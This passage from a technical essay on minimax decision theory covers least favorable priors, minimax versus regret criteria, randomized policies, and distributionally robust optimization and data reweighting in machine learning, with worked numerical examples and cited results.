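With 100 trials, the least favorable prior is Beta(5, 5) and the minimax estimate is $(X+5)/110$. Its risk is 1/484, or about 0.00207, for every $\theta$. The sample proportion $X/100$ has risk $\theta(1-\theta)/100$, which reaches 0.0025 at $\theta = 1/2$. The two risks are equal when $\theta(1-\theta) = 100/484$, at $\theta$ of about 0.29 and 0.71. The minimax estimate has lower risk between these values, and the sample proportion has lower risk outside them.

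The prior depends on how many trials the chooser plans to run:

| Trials | Least favorable Beta prior | Standard deviation of the prior | Minimax risk | Minimax estimate is better for $\theta$ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.29 | 0.0278 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.15 | 0.00207 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.05 | 0.0000245 | 0.43 and 0.57 |

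With four trials, the minimax chooser acts as if every value of the success probability $\theta$ were equally likely, but with 10,000 trials, the chooser acts as if about 95 percent sure, before seeing any data, that $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Only the number of trials has changed, so it is hard to read the prior as a belief about $\theta$.

The prior changes because it has to even out the risk. It works like $\sqrt n$ imaginary trials, half of them successes, which pull the estimate toward 1/2, lowering the risk there and raising it near 0 and 1. With more real trials, it takes more imaginary ones to have the same effect. If the chooser kept the Beta(5, 5) prior with 10,000 trials, the risk at 1/2 would be 100 times the risk at 0 or 1, and the check would fail.

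The sample size does not fix a single prior either. For any prior, the best estimate after $x$ successes is

$$\delta(x) = \frac{\int \theta^{x+1}(1-\theta)^{n-x}\,d\pi(\theta)}{\int \theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}\,d\pi(\theta)}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of $\theta$ up to $n+1$, so, as *Minimax Estimation* points out, two priors that agree on the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \ldots, \theta^{n+1}$ lead to the same estimate. With one trial, Beta(1/2, 1/2) is least favorable, and its averages are 1/2 for $\theta$ and 3/8 for $\theta^2$. A prior that puts half its weight on 0.146 and half on 0.854 has the same two averages, to rounding. Both priors give an estimate of 3/4 after a success and 1/4 after a failure, and both are least favorable, even though the first covers every value between 0 and 1 and the second allows only two.

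### Changing the loss function

Martínez, Khare and Elzo (2015), in *On the Bayesness, minimaxity and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies*, estimate how common a gene variant is in a population. Under squared error they obtain the Beta prior above, with $2n$ in place of $n$ because each of $n$ individuals carries two copies of the gene. They also consider the loss

$$L(\theta, a) = \frac{(a-\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)},$$

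which penalizes an error of a given size more heavily when the variant is very rare or very common. At $\theta = 0.01$ the penalty is about 25 times what it is at $\theta = 1/2$.

Dividing the sample proportion's risk by $\theta(1-\theta)$ gives $1/n$ for $n$ trials, whatever $\theta$ is. The sample proportion is also Bayes for this loss under the uniform prior, so it is minimax. The uniform prior works for every number of trials, so the dependence on sample size in the table comes from squared error, not from minimax estimation in general. Robbins's example is therefore evidence against combining minimax with squared error. Someone who cares about errors relative to the natural spread of the data can use the minimax standard and still report the sample proportion.

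*An analytic example of latent information prior* (Tanaka, 2018) works out a case where no constant-risk solution exists. The chooser sees one coin toss and must state the probability that the next lands heads. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones and is infinite if the chooser gives zero probability to a possible outcome. The minimax policy is to state 4/5 after heads and 1/5 after tails, compared with 3/4 and 1/4 under squared error.

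Tanaka shows that this policy is Bayes for every prior under which $\theta$ averages 1/2 and $\theta^2$ averages 2/5. One such prior is Beta(1/3, 1/3), and another puts weights 3/10, 2/5 and 3/10 on 0, 1/2 and 1. The policy's risk is $\log(5/4)$, about 0.223, at 0, 1/2 and 1, and lower in between (about 0.18 at $\theta = 1/4$). The three-point prior passes the check, so it is least favorable. Beta(1/3, 1/3) fails because it gives weight to contexts where the risk is lower, but its Bayes policy is the same minimax policy. A prior that fails the check is therefore not least favorable, but its Bayes policy may still be minimax.

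### A mean inside a known interval

Suppose an instrument gives one reading $X$, normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean $\theta$. The chooser knows that $\theta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$, and the loss is again squared error. If $m$ is small, one reading gives little information about where $\theta$ lies in the interval, so a cautious estimate stays near the middle, and its error is largest when $\theta$ is at either end.

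This suggests a prior with half its weight on $-m$ and half on $m$. A reading $x$ favors $m$ over $-m$ by a factor of $e^{2mx}$, so the Bayes estimate is

$$\delta(x) = m\,\frac{e^{mx}-e^{-mx}}{e^{mx}+e^{-mx}} = m\tanh(mx).$$

By symmetry, the estimator's risk is the same at both ends of the interval, and this is also its average risk under the prior. The check succeeds if no mean inside the interval has a higher risk. For $m=1$, the risk is about 0.45 at the ends and 0.39 in the middle. For $m=1.5$, the check fails because the risk is about 0.44 at the ends and 1.22 in the middle, where the estimate is often close to 1.5 or −1.5 even though the true mean is 0.

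Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that the two-point prior gives the unique minimax estimate when the interval $[-m, m]$ is at most about two standard deviations wide. *Comparisons of the performances of estimators of a bounded normal mean* (Dou and van Eeden) gives the exact limit as $m \approx 1.056742$, where the risk at 0 rises to equal the risk at the ends. For $m$ between 1.4 and 1.6, Casella and Strawderman found minimax estimates from priors on the three points $-m$, 0 and $m$. At $m = 1.5$, the weight on 0 is about 0.34.

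*Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (Montiel Olea and Zubova, 2026) notes that for every $m$ there is exactly one least favorable prior, and that it puts all its weight on finitely many points with equal risk. Without a bound on $\theta$, there is no least favorable prior. Finite priors of this sort also arise in other problems, and *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) derives upper limits on the number of points they need. Taken literally, the prior for $m = 1$ describes someone who is certain that the mean is exactly 1 or exactly −1, although the chooser knows only that it lies between them.

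Partial knowledge of the prior also changes the solution. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) studies a chooser who knows the probability that $\theta$ is exactly 0 but not how the remaining probability is spread. This situation is common in removing noise from signals, where many components are really zero. The chooser guards against the worst prior that fits this knowledge, an approach the paper traces to Robbins. That prior still splits the remaining probability between the two ends of the interval, but it does so for wider intervals. The limit on $m$ rises from 1.057 to about 2.28 if $\theta$ is 0 with probability 0.5, and to about 2.70 if that probability is 0.9.

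No formula gives the least favorable prior for all $m$, so researchers compute it numerically. Montiel Olea and Zubova place a grid of points on the interval and start with equal weights. At each step, they compute the Bayes estimate for the current weights, simulate one reading at each grid point, and increase each point's weight according to the squared error there. This shifts weight toward contexts where the current estimate does badly. The final prior is the average of the priors from all steps.

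They prove that, as the grid becomes finer and the number of steps grows, the worst-case risk of the resulting estimate approaches the minimax risk. A small change in the prior changes the estimate only slightly over any bounded range of readings, so the problem in the example with P and Q, where a tiny error in the prior leads to a much worse policy, does not arise. In their simulations, the computed estimates had 6 to 18 percent lower worst-case risk than the best estimate of the form "a constant times $X$". The largest reduction was at $m = 1.6$, where the computation took about 45 seconds on a personal computer. At $m = 3$ it took about two hours.

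*Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* limits how fast the risk can change, so checking a finite grid of means is enough to bound the worst-case risk over a whole interval. For a mean between 0 and $z$, moving the mean by a distance $d$ changes the risk of any estimate that stays in the interval by at most $(2z+z^2\sqrt{2/\pi})\,d$. With $z=2$, which is the case $m=1$ after shifting the interval, the factor is about 7.2. On a grid with spacing 0.001, every mean is within 0.0005 of a grid point, so the true worst-case risk is at most 0.0036 above the highest risk on the grid.

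### Worst loss and worst regret

The losses in the example with P, Q and R are also regrets, so minimizing the worst loss and minimizing the worst regret give the same answer. The two rules differ once a context has an unavoidable loss. Adding a constant to every loss in a context raises the lowest available loss there by the same amount, so regret does not change.

Suppose context A is a site with unavoidable damage of 5, so the losses become (5, 8) for P, (11, 0) for Q and (9, 4) for R. If the chooser follows P with probability $w$ and Q otherwise, the expected loss is $11-6w$ in A and $8w$ in B. Both equal 44/7, or about 6.29, when $w = 11/14$. The least favorable prior still gives A a probability of 4/7, and under that prior P and Q each have an expected loss of 44/7. The minimax-regret mixture still follows P with probability 3/7.

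If the unavoidable damage is 10, P loses 10 in A and 8 in B. Every other policy loses more than 10 in A, so P is the only minimax policy, and the least favorable prior puts all its weight on A.

| Added to every loss in A | Least favorable probability of A, for loss | Weight on P, minimax loss | Weight on P, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| 5 | 4/7 | 11/14 | 3/7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3/7 |

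An unavoidable loss of $c$ in A adds $cp$ to the average loss of every policy when A has probability $p$. This doesn't change which policies are Bayes for a given prior, but it can change which prior is least favorable. Above $p = 4/7$ the best reply is P, whose original average loss falls by 8 for each unit increase in $p$. If $c$ is below 8, the total still falls beyond 4/7, so the least favorable prior stays at $p = 4/7$. If $c$ is above 8, the total keeps rising until $p = 1$, so the least favorable prior makes A certain. For $c$ below 8, the minimax-loss mixture puts weight $(6+c)/14$ on P, so it changes with $c$ even though the least favorable prior doesn't. These mixtures are all Bayes for the same prior, so we can't tell from the prior alone whether a chooser minimizes worst loss or worst regret.

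Whether the unavoidable damage should count depends on whether the chooser must limit total loss or only avoidable loss. A chooser who can bear an expected loss of at most 7 needs the mixture with weight 11/14, because the minimax-regret mixture, with weight 3/7, loses about 8.43 in A. If the chooser is responsible only for avoidable losses, there is no reason to change the weight from 3/7.

The statistician Leonard Savage, after whom the regret criterion is often named, criticized minimax loss in 1951. Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes him as calling it "ultrapessimistic" and warning that it can lead someone to disregard any amount of relevant evidence. For example, suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures an unknown fraction $\theta$. A doctor has trial results for the new treatment, and the loss is the probability that the next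 patient is not cured.

Always using the old treatment has a loss of 1/2 in every context. Any policy that uses the new treatment after some trial result has a loss above 1/2 when $\theta$ is strictly between 0 and 1/2, because every trial result is then possible and the policy sometimes picks the worse treatment. The only minimax policy is therefore to always use the old treatment, even if the new one cured all 1,000 patients in a trial.

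Minimizing the worst regret leads to a different choice, because always using the old treatment has a regret of 1/2 if the new one cures everybody. With 100 trial patients, a doctor who switches when more than half of them recover has a worst regret of only about 0.01. This is small because a wrong choice does little harm when the two treatments are almost equally good, and the doctor rarely makes one when they are far apart.

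Manski reports a similar result for a trial of two treatments with unknown cure rates and 145 patients on each. Choosing the treatment with the higher observed cure rate has a worst regret of 0.01. A conventional significance test, which keeps one treatment unless the evidence against it is strong, has a worst regret of 0.05. For problems of this kind, the case for using regret rather than loss is strong. Manski also argues more generally that a policy with low worst regret is close to the best achievable in every context.

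### Adding a policy that nobody chooses

Regret depends on what else the chooser could have done. Suppose only two policies are available, P′ with losses (0, 5) and Q′ with losses (6, 0), and the chooser must pick one without randomizing. The lowest loss in each context is 0, so the regrets equal the losses, and P′ has the lower worst regret, 5 compared with 6.

Now add a policy T with losses (20, −4), where the negative loss is a gain. The best achievable loss in B falls from 0 to −4, so every regret in B rises by 4:

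| Policy | Losses in A and B | Regrets without T | Regrets with T | Worst regret with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P′ | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 9 | 9 |
| Q′ | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 4 | 6 |
| T | 20, −4 | not available | 20, 0 | 20 |

The chooser switches to Q′, although nobody picks T and the losses of P′ and Q′ are the same as before. P′ is still the best choice by worst loss. With mixing, the switch is only partial, as the minimax-regret mixture lowers the probability of P′ from 6/11 to 2/11 when T is added and puts no weight on T. The arithmetic is the same as for unavoidable damage, since T adds 4 to the regrets of P′ and Q′ in B. The least favorable prior for regret again stays the same, with probability 5/11 on A.

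Manski recounts that the statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Chernoff thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a requirement economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

In the same year, John Milnor's *Games against Nature* compared criteria by the properties they satisfy. Three of these properties are relevant to the examples here. Adding a constant to every loss in one context should not change how a criterion ranks the policies, but under minimax loss it can. Adding a policy should not change the ranking of the others, but under minimax regret it can. Listing a context twice, with the same losses each time, should not change the ranking either, but it can if every listed context gets equal weight. If the original table lists A twice, P's average loss is 8/3 and Q's is 4,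 so P replaces Q as the best choice.

Milnor proved that no criterion meets all three requirements if it also ranks all policies, ignores how contexts and policies are labeled, and prefers one policy to another when its loss is lower in every context. A chooser with a prior can meet all three by no longer ignoring labels. Splitting A's probability between its two copies leaves every policy's average loss unchanged.

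Defenders of regret deny that menu dependence is a fault in itself. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that one cannot judge a criterion by whether it obeys such an axiom without considering the context of the decision. Manski asks what harm the violation does. A unique minimax-regret policy is never dominated, and when there are several, at least one is generally undominated, so menu dependence does not force the chooser to take a policy that is plainly worse than another.

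This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Chernoff's complaint, because neither P′ nor Q′ dominates the other and the chooser still switches between them. A better reply is that T is a real opportunity. If the context is B, a chooser with access to T who picks P′ ends up 9 short of the best result instead of 5. The difference matters to someone who wants to stay close to the best achievable result, but much less to someone who only has to bear the loss of 5. A chooser who uses regret also has to set the list of policies as carefully as the list of contexts, since whoever writes the list of policies can influence the choice by including one that nobody will use. If T's gain in B were 6 instead of 4, even the minimax-regret mixture would put all its weight on Q′.

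## Policies that cannot be mixed

The theorems for finitely many contexts assume that the chooser can draw a policy at random, but some choosers cannot. A regulator may approve only one design, or a company may be able to afford only one system. Without mixing, a minimax policy may not be Bayes for any prior, even with two contexts. A related difficulty is that averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not mix their policies.

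### A minimax policy that is Bayes for no prior

Suppose the chooser must pick one of P, Q and R and cannot mix them. The policies' losses in A and B are (0, 8), (6, 0) and (4, 4), so R is both minimax and admissible.

If A has probability $p$, the average losses are $8(1-p)$ for P, $6p$ for Q and 4 for R. R is Bayes only if neither of the others averages less than 4. For P this requires $p \le 1/2$, and for Q it requires $p \ge 2/3$, so no prior works. The lower of P's and Q's averages peaks at 24/7, under the least favorable prior, so

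$$\min\{8(1-p),\; 6p\} \;\le\; 24/7 \;<\; 4 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Under every prior, R therefore averages at least 4/7 more than the best reply to that prior. The minimax equality also fails by 4/7, since its left side is 4 and its right side is 24/7.

A ban on mixing does not always have this effect. If R lost 3 in both contexts, it would be Bayes for every $p$ between 1/2 and 5/8. By the finite theorem, a pure policy is Bayes for some prior exactly when no mixture has lower risk in every context. This holds even if the chooser cannot mix, because a prior that makes a policy the best of the pure ones also makes it at least as good as any mixture of them. With its original losses, R fails this test because the mixture of P and Q loses only 24/7 in both contexts.

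R can become a Bayes policy if large losses are disproportionately bad. Squaring every loss gives (0, 64) for P, (36, 0) for Q and (16, 16) for R, and R is then Bayes for every $p$ between 4/9 and 3/4. R is also then minimax, even if mixing is possible. But squaring the losses changes the decision problem, and it has no justification if the original numbers already measure how bad each result is.

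### What a mixture guarantees

The mixture $\tfrac{3}{7}P + \tfrac{4}{7}Q$ has an expected loss of 24/7 in both contexts, which is lower than R's loss in either. But this is an average over the random draw between P and Q. After the draw, the chooser has either P, which can lose 8, or Q, which can lose 6, and both of these worst losses are higher than R's.

If the context does not depend on the draw, the expected loss is 24/7. This is still true if an opponent picks the context knowing the probabilities 3/7 and 4/7 but not the result. An opponent who sees the result can pick B against P and A against Q, and the expected loss rises to

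$$\tfrac{3}{7}\times 8 + \tfrac{4}{7}\times 6 = \tfrac{48}{7} \approx 6.86.$$

Against such an opponent, no mixture can beat the best pure policy. The chooser's expected loss is an average of the worst-case losses of the policies in the mixture, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Someone who expects attackers to study the deployed system before acting should therefore choose R.

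The number of draws matters too. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 machines that will all work in the same unknown context. If it draws one policy for the whole fleet and the context is B, it loses 8 per machine with probability 3/7 and nothing otherwise. If it draws separately for each machine, the average loss per machine will almost certainly be between 3 and 3.9 in either context. It could also install P on 429 machines and Q on 571 without drawing, which gives an average loss of about 3.43 in either context. That is enough for a manufacturer who cares about the total, though the owner of a single machine may still lose 6 or 8.

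A chooser who draws once between P and Q must commit to the result in advance, because applying the minimax standard again after the draw would mean rejecting either policy. If the draw gives P, the worst loss is 8, while R has a worst loss of 4 and a fresh draw has an expected loss of 24/7. Q would be rejected for the same reason. The chooser can reconsider because the result is known before anything is deployed, which weakens the defense that the draw is just one more chance event with known probabilities, like which two units come out of the crate in the inspection problem, and that risk already averages over such events. A Bayes chooser with the least favorable prior has no reason to reject the result, since P and Q both have an average loss of 24/7 under that prior, but also gains nothing by drawing.

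How often randomizing helps depends on the problem and on how the chooser measures risk. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) reviews research that identifies the risk measures under which a random decision can beat every fixed one. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) studies a planner who blocks links in a network to limit an opponent's flow and judges plans by their average result in the worst fraction of cases. A fixed plan was often optimal, but when randomizing helped, the improvement was significant.

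### Why averaging parameters is not mixing

The parameters of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model has two parameters and predicts $f_w(x) = w_1 w_2 x$. With parameters (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the model predicts $x$. With their average, (0, 0), it predicts 0 for every input. If the right answer is $x$, averaging the parameters of these two perfect models produces a model that is wrong on every input except 0.

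For simpler models, averaging parameters can do better than mixing. A loss is *convex* in the parameters if the average of two settings never has a higher loss than the average of their losses, as with squared error in linear regression. When the loss is convex, the averaged model does at least as well as the mixture in every context, and no model has to be drawn at random. The finite theorems therefore apply to single models with convex losses. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so this substitute for mixing is not available for them.

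Whole models can still be mixed by choosing one at random. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) assumes a procedure that, for any weights on the contexts, finds a solution whose average loss is within some factor of the best. Running this procedure repeatedly with suitable weights gives a probability distribution over solutions whose worst-case expected loss is within the same factor of the best any mixture can achieve. This restores the link between averages and worst cases for non-convex losses, but the guarantee again covers only the average loss over the random choice of solution.

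### Worst-case training and data mixtures

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a single model to have the lowest expected loss under the worst of several data distributions. If the distributions are $D_1, \ldots, D_K$, the parameters are $w$, and $\ell(z, w)$ is the loss on example $z$, the problem is

$$\min_w \max_k C_k(w), \qquad C_k(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_k}[\ell(z, w)].$$

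Each distribution is a context, such as one group of users. Ordinary training (*empirical risk minimization*) minimizes average loss over the training set, so each group's share of the data acts as its prior probability.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that including mixtures of the groups does not change the worst case, because the maximum always occurs at a single group. They also use a version without named groups, in which the worst case can multiply the weight of any training example by up to $1/\delta$, so the model minimizes its average loss on the worst fraction $\delta$ of the examples. They train several networks with different values of $\delta$ and use the range of the networks' predictions to measure uncertainty, so they do not have to pick one network at random.

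Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, proved three theorems that connect DRO with training on a suitable mixture of the data. Their theorems also cover a *calibrated* version of DRO, which subtracts a constant $r_k$ from each group's cost:

$$\min_w \max_k \big(C_k(w) - r_k\big).$$

If the constants $r_k$ are all equal, calibrated DRO is the same as plain DRO. If each $r_k$ is the lowest loss the model can achieve on group $k$ alone, calibrated DRO minimizes the largest regret across the groups.

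**Finitely many groups.** Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of either problem, meaning that no small change in the parameters lowers the worst cost. If the costs are differentiable, there are weights $\lambda_k \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla C_k(w^*) = 0.$$

In other words, $w^*$ is a *stationary point* of the average cost on the mixture with weights $\lambda_k$, meaning that the average has zero slope there. The proof again uses a separating hyperplane, but for gradients instead of risks. The weighted averages of the gradients form a closed convex set. If this set did not contain zero, some direction $u$ would have a positive inner product with every gradient, and a small step in the direction $-u$ would lower every group's cost. The worst cost would then fall, which contradicts the choice of $w^*$. The same argument works with only the groups whose cost is highest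 after calibration, so all the weight can be put on those groups, as a least favorable prior does.

The same result holds for an infinite family if the gradients are sufficiently well behaved and the family is *tight*, which means that for any small $\varepsilon$, one bounded region contains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability of every distribution in the family. The distribution may be a limit of mixtures rather than a mixture. Without tightness, there may be no limit. For example, if the family contains all normal distributions with variance 1, mixtures spread evenly over wider and wider intervals of means do not approach any probability distribution.

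Conversely, if $w^*$ is a local minimum of the average cost on some mixture, it is also a local minimum of calibrated DRO with $r_k = C_k(w^*)$. With these constants, every calibrated cost is zero at $w^*$, so a nearby model with a lower worst calibrated cost would have a lower cost than $w^*$ on every group. It would then have a lower average cost on the mixture, which contradicts $w^*$ being a local minimum of that average.

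The converse is easy to satisfy because it uses the solution's own losses as the constants. This works for any admissible policy, including R. Subtracting R's losses, which are 4 in both contexts, leaves worst values of 4 for P, 2 for Q and 0 for R, so R is the worst-case choice. Subtracting P's losses, 0 in A and 8 in B, leaves worst values of 0 for P, 6 for Q and 4 for R, so P becomes the worst-case choice. A chooser can therefore reach every admissible pure policy by varying the constants, but only P and Q by varying the prior.

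### A worst-case optimum that is a local maximum of the average

The first theorem guarantees only a stationary point. For convex costs every stationary point is a global minimum, so a DRO solution is also the best model for some data mixture. For non-convex costs it may be the worst model nearby. In Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, the example has a single parameter $w$ and two costs:

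$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \varepsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \varepsilon w^2.$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, and the small term $\varepsilon w^2$ only ensures that each cost has a minimum. The larger of the two costs is lowest at $w = 0$, where both are about 0.76. Their slopes there are equal and opposite, so their equally weighted average is stationary. But both curves bend downward there, so $w = 0$ is a local maximum of the average.

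With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two losses are about 1.01 and −0.96 at $w = 3$, and these values swap at $w = -3$. Their average is about 0.03 at either point and 0.76 at $w = 0$. For any prior, at least one of $w = 3$ and $w = -3$ has an expected loss of at most about 0.03, so $w = 0$ is not Bayes for any prior. The example therefore has the same structure as the choice among P, Q and R.

This also affects algorithms for solving DRO problems. A common one trains on a weighted mixture, measures each group's cost, raises the weights of the groups with high costs, and repeats. In the example, the training step finds a minimum near 3 or −3. As the algorithm raises the weight of the higher cost, that minimum eventually disappears and the parameter jumps to the other side, never settling at 0. Słowik and Bottou conclude that using such an algorithm differs little in practice from training on a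 well-chosen data mixture.

They expect very large networks to avoid the problem, because training tends to follow paths where the loss surface is almost flat except in a few directions, where it curves upward. But they acknowledge in the 2022 paper that a definitive claim would need more evidence and a formal framework, so this is a conjecture about networks in practice.

### Two groups and a choice of constants

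Słowik and Bottou illustrate DRO with a linear classifier and a population whose majority and minority need different boundaries between the two classes. Ordinary training classifies 97 percent of the majority correctly but only 58 percent of the minority. With DRO, the figures are 83 and 82 percent.

They report that average accuracy, with the two groups weighted equally, rises from 77.5 to 82.5 percent. But if the majority makes up more than about 63 percent of the population, the share of people the model classifies correctly falls. With a 90 percent majority, it falls from about 93 to 83 percent. Whether DRO improves the classifier therefore depends on whether the goal is equal treatment of the groups or the fewest mistakes overall, and that choice does not follow from the theorems.

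The calibration constants involve a similar choice. If one group's photographs come from bad cameras, its loss will be high whatever the model does. Plain DRO may then make results much worse for every other group for a tiny gain on this one. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model on each group to find the best achievable result for that group. If those results are unacceptable, DRO cannot help, because no single model can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. If they are acceptable, they can serve as the constants.

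### Searching over functions instead of parameters

Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, recover the minimax equality by searching over all bounded functions from inputs to predictions, rather than over parameters. Averaging the predictions of two such functions at every input gives another bounded function. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, this single function does at least as well in every context as choosing one of the two at random.

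For finitely many distributions and a bounded, continuous loss of this kind, they prove that one can solve the DRO problem by training on the mixture whose lowest achievable average loss is highest. The weights of that mixture are a least favorable prior. With squared error or cross-entropy (a standard loss for predicted probabilities), the best function for a mixture is essentially unique, so a function that fits this mixture perfectly also solves the DRO problem.

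Suppose all inputs are identical and the model states the probability $a$ of a positive label under squared error. The true probability is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, so the expected losses are $(a-0.9)^2 + 0.09$ and $(a-0.3)^2 + 0.21$. The least favorable mixture gives group 1 a weight of 1/3. Half of the labels in this mixture are positive, so the best prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 in both groups. Equal weights lead to a prediction of 0.6, with losses of 0.18 and 0.30. Balancing the data therefore minimizes the worst regret, which is 0.09 in both groups, but not the worst loss. Subtracting each group's unavoidable loss has the same effect as raising the weight of group 1 from 1/3 to 1/2.

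When inputs vary, the best function for a mixture with weights $\lambda_k$ is

$$f_\lambda(x) = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k(x)\, f_k(x)}{\sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k(x)},$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the density of input $x$ in group $k$ and $f_k$ is the best predictor for that group. It weights each predictor by the probability that $x$ came from its group. A trainer can thus fit one model per group, search for the least favorable weights, and then either combine the models or train a new one on the weighted data. In tests with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, this raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.9 percent relative to balancing the data when the groups differed moderately in their labels.

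The theorem does not cover the linear classifier in the two-group example, because a linear classifier cannot represent every bounded function. A large neural network can come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, but only if training finds nearly the best function for each mixture. Real training sets are finite, and a network large enough to represent almost any function can also fit its training examples exactly.

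### When reweighting changes almost nothing

A model that fits every training example exactly has zero training loss in every group, so it is minimax and also Bayes for every prior. The equivalence holds trivially, but it concerns only the training data. Many different models may achieve zero training loss, and their losses on new data can differ widely.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that changing the weights may not even change which of these models training finds. They study any method that repeatedly minimizes a weighted average of the losses on the training examples, including methods such as DRO that change the weights during training. For a linear model with squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

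$$\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^{(t)} = -\eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \big(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\big),$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Every change is a combination of the inputs $x_i$, whatever the weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one setting of the parameters reachable in this way fits all the examples. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore leads to the same model.

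An experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, confirmed this. Ordinary training, fixed weights that balance the two digits, and DRO all converged to the same linear model. For wide neural networks, the difference between the methods' predictions provably shrinks to zero as the width grows, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value. Regularization, a penalty that discourages large parameters, changes this conclusion only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly. When the methods converge to the same model, knowing the training weights doesn't help predict which contexts the model will handle well.

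More recent work largely confirms the result and clarifies its limits. *Contextures* (2025) restates it, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews findings that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones. *Thumb on the Scale* also studies a setting where weights still matter: the trainer keeps a network's learned features and refits only its last layer, with fewer parameters than examples.

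Weights can also matter if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two common digits with 100 images each and two rare ones with 10 each. The network separated the common digits by step 40 under ordinary training, but the rare ones only at step 183. It improved on all four together by step 70 when each digit was weighted in inverse proportion to its frequency. They explain this with a simplified model in which the speed of learning a distinction depends on how many examples support it. Rare distinctions therefore take about $\sqrt{10}$ times as long to learn when common digits have 10 times as many images. Reweighting evens out the speeds without changing the final model.

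Strong regularization is another way to make the weights affect the trained model. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which applies a form of DRO to a language model with about three billion parameters, stronger regularization improved held-out results for every group and narrowed the differences between groups. In Słowik and Bottou's explanation, regularization acts like replacing each training example with a set of similar examples. If the model can no longer fit everything exactly, fitting one group better means fitting another worse, so both DRO and reweighting have an effect.

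*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, with a proof that its DRO algorithm converges for non-convex losses. It also reports better results than ordinary training on several tasks, including unbalanced data and adversarial attacks. The method penalizes large parameters and large departures from a starting set of group weights. The weaker the penalty on departures, the further the weights can move from this fixed prior toward the worst case. These results are compatible with those of Zhai and colleagues, whose theorems concern training to convergence with little or no regularization. But even when the algorithm converges, the resulting model may not be Bayes for its final weights, because with non-convex losses the algorithm may stop at a model that is not the best for any mixture.

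## Infinitely many contexts

A success probability can be any number between 0 and 1, and an unknown mean can be any number. The finite theorems cover neither case. They extend to the success probability under some conditions on the policies and their risks, but not to the unbounded mean. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, no prior is least favorable, and the most natural minimax policy is not Bayes for any prior. If there are three or more means to estimate, another policy dominates this policy.

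### A theorem for compact sets of contexts

A set of contexts is *compact* if every infinite sequence of contexts in it has a subsequence that approaches some context in the set. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes its ends. The number line is not compact, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … approaches a number.

*Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) states the theorem for a compact set of contexts. If every policy's risk is a continuous function of the context and the risk set is closed from below, then the Bayes policies form an *essentially complete class*. This means that for every policy outside the class, some policy inside it has a risk at least as low in every context.

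The proof follows the finite one, with a risk function in place of the list of risks. A hyperplane again separates the risk set from the set of continuous functions that lie below the admissible policy's risk function everywhere. The hyperplane is now given by a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to every continuous function, instead of by a list of weights. By the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, if the set of contexts is compact, any such rule is a weighted integral over that set. The weights give a prior for which the admissible policy is Bayes.

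This leaves the policies that are not Bayes. Duanmu and Roy (2016) prove in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that if the set of contexts is compact and risks are continuous, then for each of these policies, another policy improves on it by at least a fixed margin in every context. The chooser can take the policy with the largest margin, which is Bayes because no other policy improves on it by a fixed margin everywhere. Choosing the largest margin requires a slightly stronger form of closedness: if policies achieve margins that approach a limit, some policy must achieve that limit.

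Each condition rules out a different failure. Without closedness, there may be no best policy, as in the earlier example where policy $n$ has loss $1 + 1/n$ in both contexts.

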